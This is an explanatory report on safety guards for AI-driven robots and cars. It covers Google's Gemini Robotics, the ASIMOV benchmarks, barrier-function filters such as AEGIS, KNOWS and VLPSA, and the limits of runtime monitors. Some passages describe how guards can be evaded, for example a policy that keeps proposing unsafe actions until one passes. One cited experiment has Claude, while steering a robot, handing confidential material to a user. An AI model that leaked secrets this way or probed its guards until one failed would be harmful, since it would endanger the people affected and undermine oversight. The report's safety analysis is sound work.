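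### Judgement in the model, force limits outside it

*Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes the first version of Google's robot vision-language-action (VLA) model, which Google built on Gemini 2.0. Google kept traditional safety measures such as collision avoidance and force limits, according to pixelsham's *Google Gemini Robotics*, a repost of an Ars Technica article. The model's role is semantic safety, such as not handing a toddler a cup of hot coffee.

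*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes two models that now share the work. The reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, observes the room, talks to people, plans the steps of a task and tracks progress. The VLA, Gemini Robotics 2, turns each step into movement. Unlike Waymo's Gemini-trained model, which only advises another network, ER 2 directs the robot's work. Since *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the VLA has also been able to write out its thinking before it moves, and Google trains its robot models to reason explicitly about whether an action would break a safety rule.

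Google built ER 2 from Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the model card, Google DeepMind (2026) reports that ER 2 follows Gemini's policies against harmful content about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash does. The further training on robotics seems to have left those refusals intact. But this result covers only the text ER 2 writes, and a VLA might still lose some of its backbone's judgement when it is trained to control a robot.

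Balance is no longer clearly a job for conventional controllers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* reports that the latest VLA controls a humanoid "from feet to fingertips" and dynamically balances its centre of gravity while it steps, squats and bends. A simpler controller may still run underneath. But if the robot needs the VLA to stay upright, a guard cannot just disconnect the VLA when it makes a bad decision. Ding and colleagues found the same difficulty with the Unitree G1.

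ER 2 can also detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a similar ability in the 1.5 models as research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so a factory would still need a certified stop function. For the walking humanoid in the Digit example, each extra second of reaction time also adds 2.6 metres to the required separation.

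Google DeepMind compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. Customers must provide some of the operational safeguards, since Google has not tested the models on every robot and makes users responsible for operating them safely. One weakness of the semantic safeguards is that ER 2 and the VLA both come from Gemini, so they may share mistakes, such as taking a clear bottle of bleach for water.

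Google released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. On Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, an Apollo 2 running it picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the right order, with 96% success. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose the number of trials or how long they lasted. Like the success rate from Figure's home trials, the 96% measures usefulness more than safety.

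### How Google tests semantic safety

Google's main test of this judgement is ASIMOV, a set of questions about physical danger that Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues introduced in 2025. They used generative models to turn hospital injury reports and pictures of real scenes into undesirable situations. For example, a report of a toddler scalded by tea could become a question about whether a robot should hand a toddler a cup.

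They also tested constitutions, which are written rules given to the model with each question. They had a model generate rules from the data and then amend them to allow for exceptions. With the best generated constitution, the model's answers agreed with people's 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or a human-written one.

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues extended the benchmark to realistic images and to videos in which a safe scene becomes dangerous. A model must identify both the danger and when to intervene. Google DeepMind's safety page shows one such task, in which a child approaches an electrical outlet. The model identifies electric shock as the risk and 3.5 seconds into the video as the last moment to intervene. Jindal and colleagues also trained models to reason about a particular robot's limits, since a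 box that is safe for one arm to lift may be too heavy for another.

IT Brief UK reported that ER 2 is Google's safest robotics model so far on this second version of ASIMOV. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) write that it is better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. Those comparisons show progress, but to decide whether a robot can work near children, a buyer would need to know how often ER 2 misses dangers in scenes like those in the buyer's own building.

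### From a right answer to a safe action

A model that answers correctly may still act badly. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a benchmark called AgentSafe that scores perception, planning and execution separately. Many of the agents tested perceived a hazard but did not plan around it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) adds that even models with strong perception refused almost none of the hazardous instructions. In another benchmark, SafeAgentBench, agents in simulated homes refused only 5–10% of such instructions. These results come from models older than ER 2, which may do much better.

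One likely reason is that an ASIMOV question directs the model's attention to safety, whereas an instruction such as "put the pan on the stove" does not mention it. If a tea towel is beside the burner, the robot has to notice it unprompted and move it first. IS-Bench tests situations like this in 161 simulated household scenarios. Agents instructed to reason about safety acted more safely in these scenarios but completed fewer tasks.

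A guard that only blocks actions doesn't help much with the towel either. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that such guards abort the task, but the robot should remove the hazard and carry on.

Google's ASIMOV-Agentic, introduced with ER 2, comes closer to testing action. It measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, which are the requests it uses to work with the VLA, and whether it asks a person for help when it is unsure. It does not test the movement itself. For example, ER 2 might correctly approve "put the cup on the shelf", and the VLA might then knock a vase off the shelf.

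### How a control barrier function works

The vase is a problem of geometry, which a program can handle without any knowledge of vases. The usual tool is a control barrier function, a number *h* that measures how far the machine is from danger. It is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The guard works as follows:

1. The policy proposes a command *u*_policy.
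2. The guard calculates *h* from the positions of the robot and the obstacles.
3. It works out how fast *h* would change under any given command.
4. It allows only commands for which d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*·*h*, where *α* is a positive number that the engineer chooses.
5. Of those, it sends the robot the command *u* that makes |*u* − *u*_policy|² smallest, which is the policy's own command whenever that is safe.

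The condition in step 4 lets *h* fall quickly when it is large, but more slowly as it nears zero. At zero, the condition does not let *h* fall at all, so a machine that starts safe stays safe.

Suppose a gripper moves in a straight line towards an obstacle and must stay at least 2 centimetres away from it. Then *h* is the distance to the obstacle minus 2 centimetres, and it shrinks at the gripper's speed. With *α* = 10 per second, the condition becomes *u* ≤ 10*h*. The policy outputs a constant speed of 0.5 metres per second.

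| Distance to obstacle | *h* | Highest permitted speed | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 cm | 10 cm | 1.0 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 7 cm | 5 cm | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 5 cm | 3 cm | 0.3 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 3 cm | 1 cm | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 2 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The guard does nothing until the gripper is within 7 centimetres of an obstacle, then slows it smoothly. In three dimensions, it reduces only the part of the movement towards the obstacle, so the gripper can slide past.

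If the obstacle moves towards the gripper at 0.2 metres per second, *h* shrinks at the sum of the two speeds, and the condition becomes *u* ≤ 10*h* − 0.2. When *h* is 1 centimetre, the highest permitted speed is −0.1 metres per second, so the gripper has to back away.

The proof assumes that the guard corrects the command continuously. At 20 corrections a second, the gripper can cover half of the remaining *h* between corrections, which is safe. At five corrections a second, the guard would let a gripper 5 centimetres from the obstacle move at 0.3 metres per second for 0.2 seconds, so it would travel 6 centimetres and hit the obstacle.

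Like the other rule-based guards, this guard depends on perception. If the camera places the surface 3 centimetres too far away, the gripper stops 2 centimetres short of the estimated position, which is 1 centimetre past the real surface.

The guard also cannot treat everything as an obstacle, because the robot has to touch the object it is picking up. Some component must therefore use the instruction and object recognition to tell the target from the clutter around it.

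### AEGIS

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts a guard of this kind around π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. The system, AEGIS, gives a vision-language model the instruction and a camera image and asks it to name the most critical obstacle, for example "red milk carton". A second network finds the carton in the image, and depth measurements locate it in space. AEGIS then encloses the carton in one ellipsoid and the gripper in another. The barrier function is the distance between the two ellipsoids. Correcting a command takes about a third of a millisecond.

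The researchers built a benchmark, SafeLIBERO, by adding obstacles to 16 simulated tasks for a Franka arm, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet. The obstacles stood either close to the target or in the arm's path. In 1,600 attempts, π0.5 alone avoided collisions 17% of the time and completed 58% of the tasks. With AEGIS, it avoided collisions 69% of the time and completed 68% of the tasks. When the arm could move its gripper but not rotate it, AEGIS avoided collisions 78% of the time.

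Task success rose partly because collisions spoil tasks. An arm that knocks over a carton may bury the object it was meant to pick up. The benchmark's designers put obstacles where the arm was likely to hit them, so π0.5's collision rate of more than 80% isn't an estimate of how often the policy hits things in an ordinary kitchen.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if AEGIS identifies the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoids fully enclose both. Most of the remaining collisions happened when those assumptions failed. Sometimes the vision-language model named the wrong object. Sometimes the program put the right object in the wrong place, or discarded so many of its depth points that it modeled the object as too small. In other cases the arm's elbow or forearm, which AEGIS does not protect, hit something.

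Hu and colleagues also ran π0.5 on a real Franka arm, with two tasks and two arrangements of obstacles. The policy hit the obstacles on its own but avoided them with AEGIS. The team presents this as a video without collision rates, so it shows that the method can run on hardware but gives little evidence of how dependable it is there.

### Filters that follow moving obstacles

An obstacle may move after a filter has located it at the start of a task. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added obstacles to SafeLIBERO that moved for a second and a half during the task. A filter modelled on AEGIS hardly helped, even though the simulator gave it the obstacle's exact starting position. The arm collided in 71% of attempts with the filter, compared with 76% for π0.5 alone.

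Their own filter, KNOWS, which tracks every object with cameras, reduced that to 27%. It identifies the object the arm is trying to pick up by reading the policy's attention, the internal weights that determine which parts of the image influence the output. One small part of π0.5 consistently attends to the target. KNOWS exempts that object and treats the rest as obstacles. If no object stands out, it treats them all as obstacles. Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds, so KNOWS can repeat it at every step.

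This makes the guard depend on the policy it is guarding. If π0.5 reaches for a vase when told to pick up the cup beside it, its attention will be on the vase. KNOWS would then exempt the vase and protect the cup. A separate vision-language model might identify the right object, but it is too slow to run at every step.

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm. It turns depth readings into a map of occupied space and calculates a barrier function from it by solving Poisson's equation. The solution is positive in open space and falls smoothly to zero at every surface, like the temperature in an evenly heated room whose obstacles are kept at zero degrees. When the gripper picks something up, the filter treats the object as part of the arm, so a held ladle can't knock a glass off the table.

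On SafeLIBERO, VLPSA raised the share of collision-free attempts from 23% to 91%, the highest rate among the filters Wilkinson and colleagues compared. The robot also completed more tasks with the filter than without it. Wilkinson and colleagues then tested VLPSA on a real Franka arm in clutter, with people and objects moving into its workspace.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) applies safety constraints earlier, while π0.5 is still generating a movement by refining random numbers over several rounds. The simulator supplied the obstacles' positions, so the results don't include the perception errors that caused most of AEGIS's failures.

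| Filter | Source of obstacle positions | Attempts without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Cameras, at the start | 17% → 69% | 58% → 68% |
| KNOWS, still obstacles | Cameras, at every step | 18% → 73% | 56% → 69% |
| KNOWS, moving obstacles | Cameras, at every step | 24% → 73% | 69% → 69% |
| Constrained flow matching, one of four task groups | Simulator | 23% → 84% | 54% → 86% |
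| VLPSA | Depth readings, updated continually | 23% → 91% | Higher than without the filter |

The first number in each pair is for π0.5 alone. The rows are only roughly comparable, because the teams tested under different conditions. English and colleagues' figures for AEGIS match those Hu and colleagues published, which came from tests limited to 300 steps per attempt. English and colleagues' own method averaged 306 steps and took 484 in one scenario, so it apparently had more time to finish.

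Averages also obscure drops in success on the longest tasks, where AEGIS lowered π0.5's success rate from 54% to 46%, and KNOWS lowered it from 47% to 35% when the obstacle stood in the arm's path. Hu and colleagues explain that a filter can prevent a collision but push the arm into a position that rarely occurs in the policy's training data, such as unusually high above the table, where the policy behaves erratically and can't recover. Long tasks give this more chances to happen.

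### Training constraints into the policy

SafeVLA, also from 2025, changes the policy itself through reinforcement learning with two scores, a reward for completing the task and a cost for unsafe events such as collisions. In the standard form of this method, training maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit *d*. The program subtracts *λ* times the cost from the reward, and raises *λ* while the average cost exceeds *d*.

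In simulated homes, SafeVLA reduced the total penalty for safety violations by 84% compared with an earlier method, while task success rose slightly. The result can't be ranked against the filters on SafeLIBERO because SafeVLA used different tasks and reported this total rather than the share of attempts with a collision.

Training can discourage any behaviour that a simulator can score, even if nobody can write a formula for it. The finished policy needs no extra perception system. Because it is trained to avoid obstacles, it should also be able to continue its task afterwards, which would address the problem AEGIS had on long tasks.

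But a limit on the average permits concentrated failures. Suppose *d* is five collisions per 100 tasks, and 5% of the training scenes contain a glass table. A policy that hits every glass table and nothing else meets the limit exactly. Hu and colleagues criticise such training for treating safety as a "soft objective", and note that it is expensive and must be repeated for each new policy.

Trained-in safety and external filters have different weaknesses in unfamiliar scenes. A trained policy may encounter an object unlike any in its training data, and nothing in the training guarantees that it will still act safely. VLPSA's filter only needs to detect that something occupies a space, without recognising what it is, so it handles unfamiliar objects as well as familiar ones. It fails when its map is wrong, for example when a depth camera misses a transparent wine glass. AEGIS and KNOWS fall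 between the two because each depends on networks that recognise objects.

None of these filters would stop a robot from handing hot coffee to a toddler. Some semantic rules can be expressed as geometric constraints, though, and Park and colleagues cite earlier work by Brunke and colleagues that enforces such rules with barrier functions. A vision-language model might identify a laptop and a full cup, and the filter would then treat the space above the laptop as an obstacle while the gripper held the cup. The filter could enforce that boundary many times a second, but if the model mistook the laptop for a tray, the boundary would never be set.

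## What the guards show about trust in the model

The table compares the nine builders and the research filters. The last component that can change the motion has final authority.

| Case | Final authority over motion | What the guard measures | Is the guard learned? | What the backbone contributes | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Validation layer | Collisions, physical limits, traffic law | At least partly | Hints about unusual scenes | Crash record and recalls for the whole car |
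| NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz | Human driver, then the evaluator | Confidence in Alpamayo, perhaps also broken rules | Undisclosed | Driving, including reasoning about rare scenes | Reporters' rides, a crash-test rating |
| Mobileye | RSS, plus a driver in supervised cars | Gaps and speeds | Rules no, perception yes | Choice of training scenes, perhaps advice on unusual ones | Proofs, an audit of safety management |
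| Wayve | Human driver | Mostly undisclosed | Probably | Undisclosed | Journalists' rides, Wayve's own figures |
| Tesla | Driver in cars it sells; the network in taxis, with remote help | Mostly undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Crash reports, mileage totals |
| Agility | Safety controller, inside barriers | Mostly undisclosed | No, except Digit 5's detector of people | Nothing in the balancing network | 65,000 hours, all behind barriers |
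| Figure | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Common sense about goals | 420 home trials, allegations in a lawsuit |
| 1X | No known guard; a soft, light body reduces the harm | Nothing | No | Chores that NEO does alone | Company specifications |
| Google DeepMind | The customer's own safety controls | Collisions, force | Usually not | Planning, and judging what is harmful | Benchmark scores |
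| Research filters | The filter | Distance to obstacles | Formula no, perception often | The task itself | Mostly simulated trials |

Builders who trust their models still have at least four reasons to add guards: standards and liability, faulty hardware, slow models, and rare failures that no practical test can rule out. The guards alone therefore don't show that builders distrust the models inside.

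### Standards and faulty hardware

Safety standards mostly apply to a type of machine, whatever software runs it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive* describes engineers deciding where a product falls on a spectrum from vehicle to robot to vacuum cleaner, then adopting the matching standards. Agility Robotics has to plan for American workplace safety rules and a new EU machinery regulation that takes effect in early 2027. Andrew Singletary, whose company 3Laws sells guards, warns in Electronic Design's *The Case for a Safety-First Foundation in Embodied AI* (2025) that a robot with no safety system exposes its maker to significant legal risk.

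If standards explain the guards, the guards should vary more with the machine and its market than with the model, and among humanoids they do. Digit has a rated safety controller and a wall around it, although the network that moves it has no pretrained backbone. Figure's robot gets its goals from a vision-language model, yet Figure has published far less about what limits the robot. If builders guarded robots because they distrusted backbones, one would expect Figure's robot to be the more heavily guarded of the two.

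Standards explain the second driving stack in the Mercedes-Benz CLA less well. NVIDIA spent six or seven years on it, even though the driver remains responsible throughout, and it seems unlikely that a standard would require that much work.

Sensors and chips can also fail, however good the policy is. A builder worried mainly about such failures would duplicate the hardware and give the guard its own sensors. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a filter using the planner's camera stream or map can fail along with the planner if that input is corrupted. Waymo's duplicate computer is consistent with a concern about hardware failure. The CLA's second stack uses the same cameras and radars as Alpamayo and may run on the same chip, so it mainly protects against Alpamayo misreading good sensor data.

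### Slow models

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes a common setup in which large models check the robot's behaviour about once a second, while a fast filter handles the geometry. A car at 20 metres per second travels 20 metres between such checks, so the large model is too slow to brake for a pedestrian.

Slowness may explain why Waymo's Gemini-trained model only advises instead of controlling the car, but it does not explain why Alpamayo has a guard, because NVIDIA has given Alpamayo the controls and still kept the evaluator.

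### What testing cannot rule out

Suppose a car causes fatal crashes at a rate of *p* per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is about e^(−*pn*). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, a builder has to drive so far that a car with a rate of *p* would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

e^(−*pn*) ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 20 / *p*, or about 3/*p*

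For a rate of one per 100 million miles, that is about 300 million miles without a failure. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need nearly 14 years to drive that far. A single fatal crash raises the requirement to about 474 million miles.

The research organisation RAND published the best-known version of this calculation in 2016. It used the American death rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles, which gives the 275 million miles that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. Testing for injuries takes much less driving. At RAND's figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without a reported injury would be enough.

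The calculation has known weaknesses. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list exchange, Ladkin (2025) complains that RAND's researchers overlooked earlier aerospace work on the same problem. Philip Koopman had already written there that RAND's paper is dated and that others have since explored the limits of such calculations. One limit is that the formula assumes the car does not change. Strictly, every software update restarts the count of miles, and Waymo's school-bus fault came from an update. Waymo had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026, but with many versions of its software.

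A guard can reduce the test driving needed. Suppose 3 million miles without a potentially fatal error show that the policy makes fewer than one per million miles, and about 300 staged errors, all caught, show that the guard misses fewer than one in 100. If the two fail independently, the combination meets the target of one in 100 million miles, with at least 90% confidence, after a hundredth of the driving needed to test the policy alone. Shared causes of failure, such as low sun in the earlier calculation, can invalidate this result, but the approach remains attractive even to a builder who has never seen the policy make a mistake.

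This explanation comes closest to the reason Jensen Huang gave for the CLA's second stack. In Rev's transcript he adds that "all safety systems should have diversity and redundancy", which is a rule about safety systems in general, not a judgment of Alpamayo. A builder who won't treat the policy as safe without proof does distrust it in a sense, but a policy trained from scratch on driving data would lack the same proof.

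### Which observations point to the backbone

Many controllers without a language backbone have guards. Hobbs and colleagues list uses in air traffic control, spacecraft, aircraft engines, walking robots and robot arms. In 2024 the US Air Force Test Pilot School put 3Laws' guard on an experimental jet, where it kept human pilots within limits on altitude, area and g-force, according to Singletary.

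The presence of a guard therefore provides almost no evidence about inherited behaviour. Suppose 95% of builders who trusted their backbone would install a guard, and 99% of those who did not trust it would do so. If someone initially thought trust and distrust equally likely, learning that a company had a guard would raise their estimate of the chance of distrust from 50% to about 51%.

A builder reveals more about its trust in the backbone by treating it differently from its other networks. Waymo lets one large network, trained to drive, generate the car's path, but limits the Gemini-trained model to hints. That looks like a judgement about the kind of model, although the problems Waymo cites with speed and spatial awareness could fully explain it. If Waymo still limits a vision-language model to hints once one is fast and spatially competent enough to plan the path, those problems were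 not the real reason. Waymo calls its validation layer "non-negotiable" for operating safely at scale, so that guard at least is likely to stay.

The CLA's evaluator stops relying on the model case by case, when confidence is low. If that happens mostly in rare scenes, NVIDIA is not trusting inherited knowledge alone to get the car through them. But poor driving skill would also lower confidence, and the evaluator has no obvious way to distinguish the two causes.

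Google DeepMind, by contrast, relies on the model to judge that a toddler should not get hot coffee, and a force limit would not catch a mistake in that judgement. This reliance is weaker evidence of trust than it looks, because Google may have no better way to make that judgement.

An experiment could distinguish between these readings. Waymo's researchers trained EMMA once from Gemini's weights and once from random weights. A builder could train a guarded policy both ways and count how often the guard overrode each version in ordinary and unusual scenes. If the guard overrode the pretrained version more often than the other in unusual scenes, distrust of behaviour inherited from pretraining would be justified. No builder in the table has published such a count.

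### Do guards make robot alignment research less necessary?

Alignment research tries to make a model's aims and judgement match what people want. If a guard prevents harm regardless of the model's aims, developing alignment methods specifically for robot policies might seem a poor use of effort.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when a guard can offer that kind of protection. Many guards test each proposed action separately, which is not enough if the policy can propose another action after a rejection. If the test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe actions and its mistakes are independent, a policy that proposes ten unsafe actions has a 40% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With fifty, the chance is 92%.

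To fix this, the guard can calculate the whole set of permitted actions before it considers any proposal, and limit the chance that the set contains any unsafe action. Control barrier functions do this when the guard knows exactly where everything is. If the fallback is also sound and the policy can't bypass the guard, the limit on risk stays the same even if someone retrains the policy, replaces it or makes it malicious, though a bad policy still makes the robot less useful.

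Wan and colleagues do not discuss alignment research, so the conclusion about research priorities is an inference from their result. Others make similar but weaker claims. Singletary argues that a safety system reduces the need for the rest of the software to be inherently safe. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) recommends applying run-time control from robotics to chatbots, so that their safety does not depend on training alone.

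But Wan and colleagues also prove a limit. If two situations look the same to the guard but call for different decisions, the guard can't be both reliable and useful. For example, a robot may be about to fill a glass from one of two identical clear bottles, one holding water and the other bleach. If the guard allows the bleach at most 1% of the time, it will also allow the water at most 1% of the time. The guard needs more information, rather than better mathematics, to tell the bottles apart, such as a label it can read or a memory of who filled the bottle.

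The forum post *Open questions in physical AI safety* draws the opposite conclusion about priorities. It argues that current guards protect "the wrong layer", because they stop a robot from bumping into people but leave the model's decisions unguarded. One of its examples is a rescuer who breaks a patient's ribs during resuscitation. A force sensor cannot distinguish this from an assault that uses the same force.

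The post goes too far in calling collisions a solved problem, since even the best filter on SafeLIBERO left collisions in 9% of attempts. Its main point still holds, because eliminating those collisions would not solve the problem with the bleach.

Two groups argue that robots need their own alignment methods. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude, while steering a robot, photographed confidential material and gave it to the user, although it refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson add that existing standards cover harm from impact, but not a robot that gently hands a knife to a toddler. Both groups have founded organisations to promote or carry out this research, so they would benefit if others agreed. Karne and Balaji's *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026)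 offers some independent support. It found in simulation that robot training appears to weaken a backbone model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and that outside guards miss much of the harm that a request only implies.

A third position is that guards should learn to judge meaning themselves. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, agree that physical filters can't recognise a dangerous knife handover. But they don't want to rely on the policy's training either, because if it fails, nothing else stops an unsafe action. They propose one gate for plans and another for movements. If a child walks towards a robot carrying a hot pan, the first gate could let the robot continue as long as the second can keep the robot and child apart. The second gate would then increase the clearance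 from 0.3 metres to 1 metre and slow the robot, which could still put the pan down, but farther away. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond alignment*, also call for layered guards that take context into account.

Kim and colleagues concede that a guard built on a large model may share training data, and therefore mistakes, with the policy it checks. Their proposal also requires some model to recognize that a hot pan near a child is dangerous. If that model is in the guard, researchers still have to align and test its judgement, instead of the policy's. This may be easier, since the guard only has to approve or refuse actions and doesn't also have to perform the task, but much of the work is specific to robots.

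On balance, the case that guards make such research more necessary is stronger for robots that handle things in homes than for cars. Alt and colleagues note that driving safety centres on avoiding collisions, whereas most physical work requires contact. A guard based on distance therefore covers more of what can go wrong on a road, though not everything, as the stopped school buses showed. Builders can also avoid some semantic questions by forbidding an activity, as California did with Waymo's freeway driving. A home robot that may not touch knives or boiling water needs less judgement, but it is also less useful.

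*Open questions in physical AI safety* says that if safety trained into a policy held up in the field, in unfamiliar conditions and under deliberate attack, that would count against enforcing safety outside the model. It would also strengthen the case for alignment research. A guard that reliably caught semantic errors without a large model of its own would have the opposite effect, but nothing in the table comes close to doing that.

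### Whether a guard invites a worse policy

Developers who know that a guard will catch mistakes may put less effort into preventing them. Guards are partly meant to allow this. *RTAEval* (2023) presents run-time assurance as a way to use experimental controllers in public before anyone can assure their safety. Singletary compares guards to the bumpers in a bowling alley and says they let engineers experiment boldly.

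The danger is in the errors the guard does not cover. Suppose a policy makes ten collision errors and one semantic error in 100,000 hours, and its guard catches 99% of the collision errors and none of the semantic ones. On average, 1.1 errors get through. The developer releases a cheaper version that makes twice as many errors of both kinds. Uncaught collision errors rise only from 0.1 to 0.2, which still looks excellent, but total uncaught errors double to 2.2, and nearly all of the increase is semantic.

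A guard can also improve the policy. Singletary points out that a guard can record what the policy tried to do and why that was unsafe, and Kim and colleagues suggest training policies to stop proposing actions that the guard will reject. So far, the evidence on which effect is larger consists of arguments like these, some from people who sell guards. The most direct evidence would be the number of guard interventions per mile or per hour in successive releases. If that number rose while the crash rate stayed level, the developer would be relying more on the guard. Waymo and NVIDIA could calculate it from their own logs, but neither has published it.
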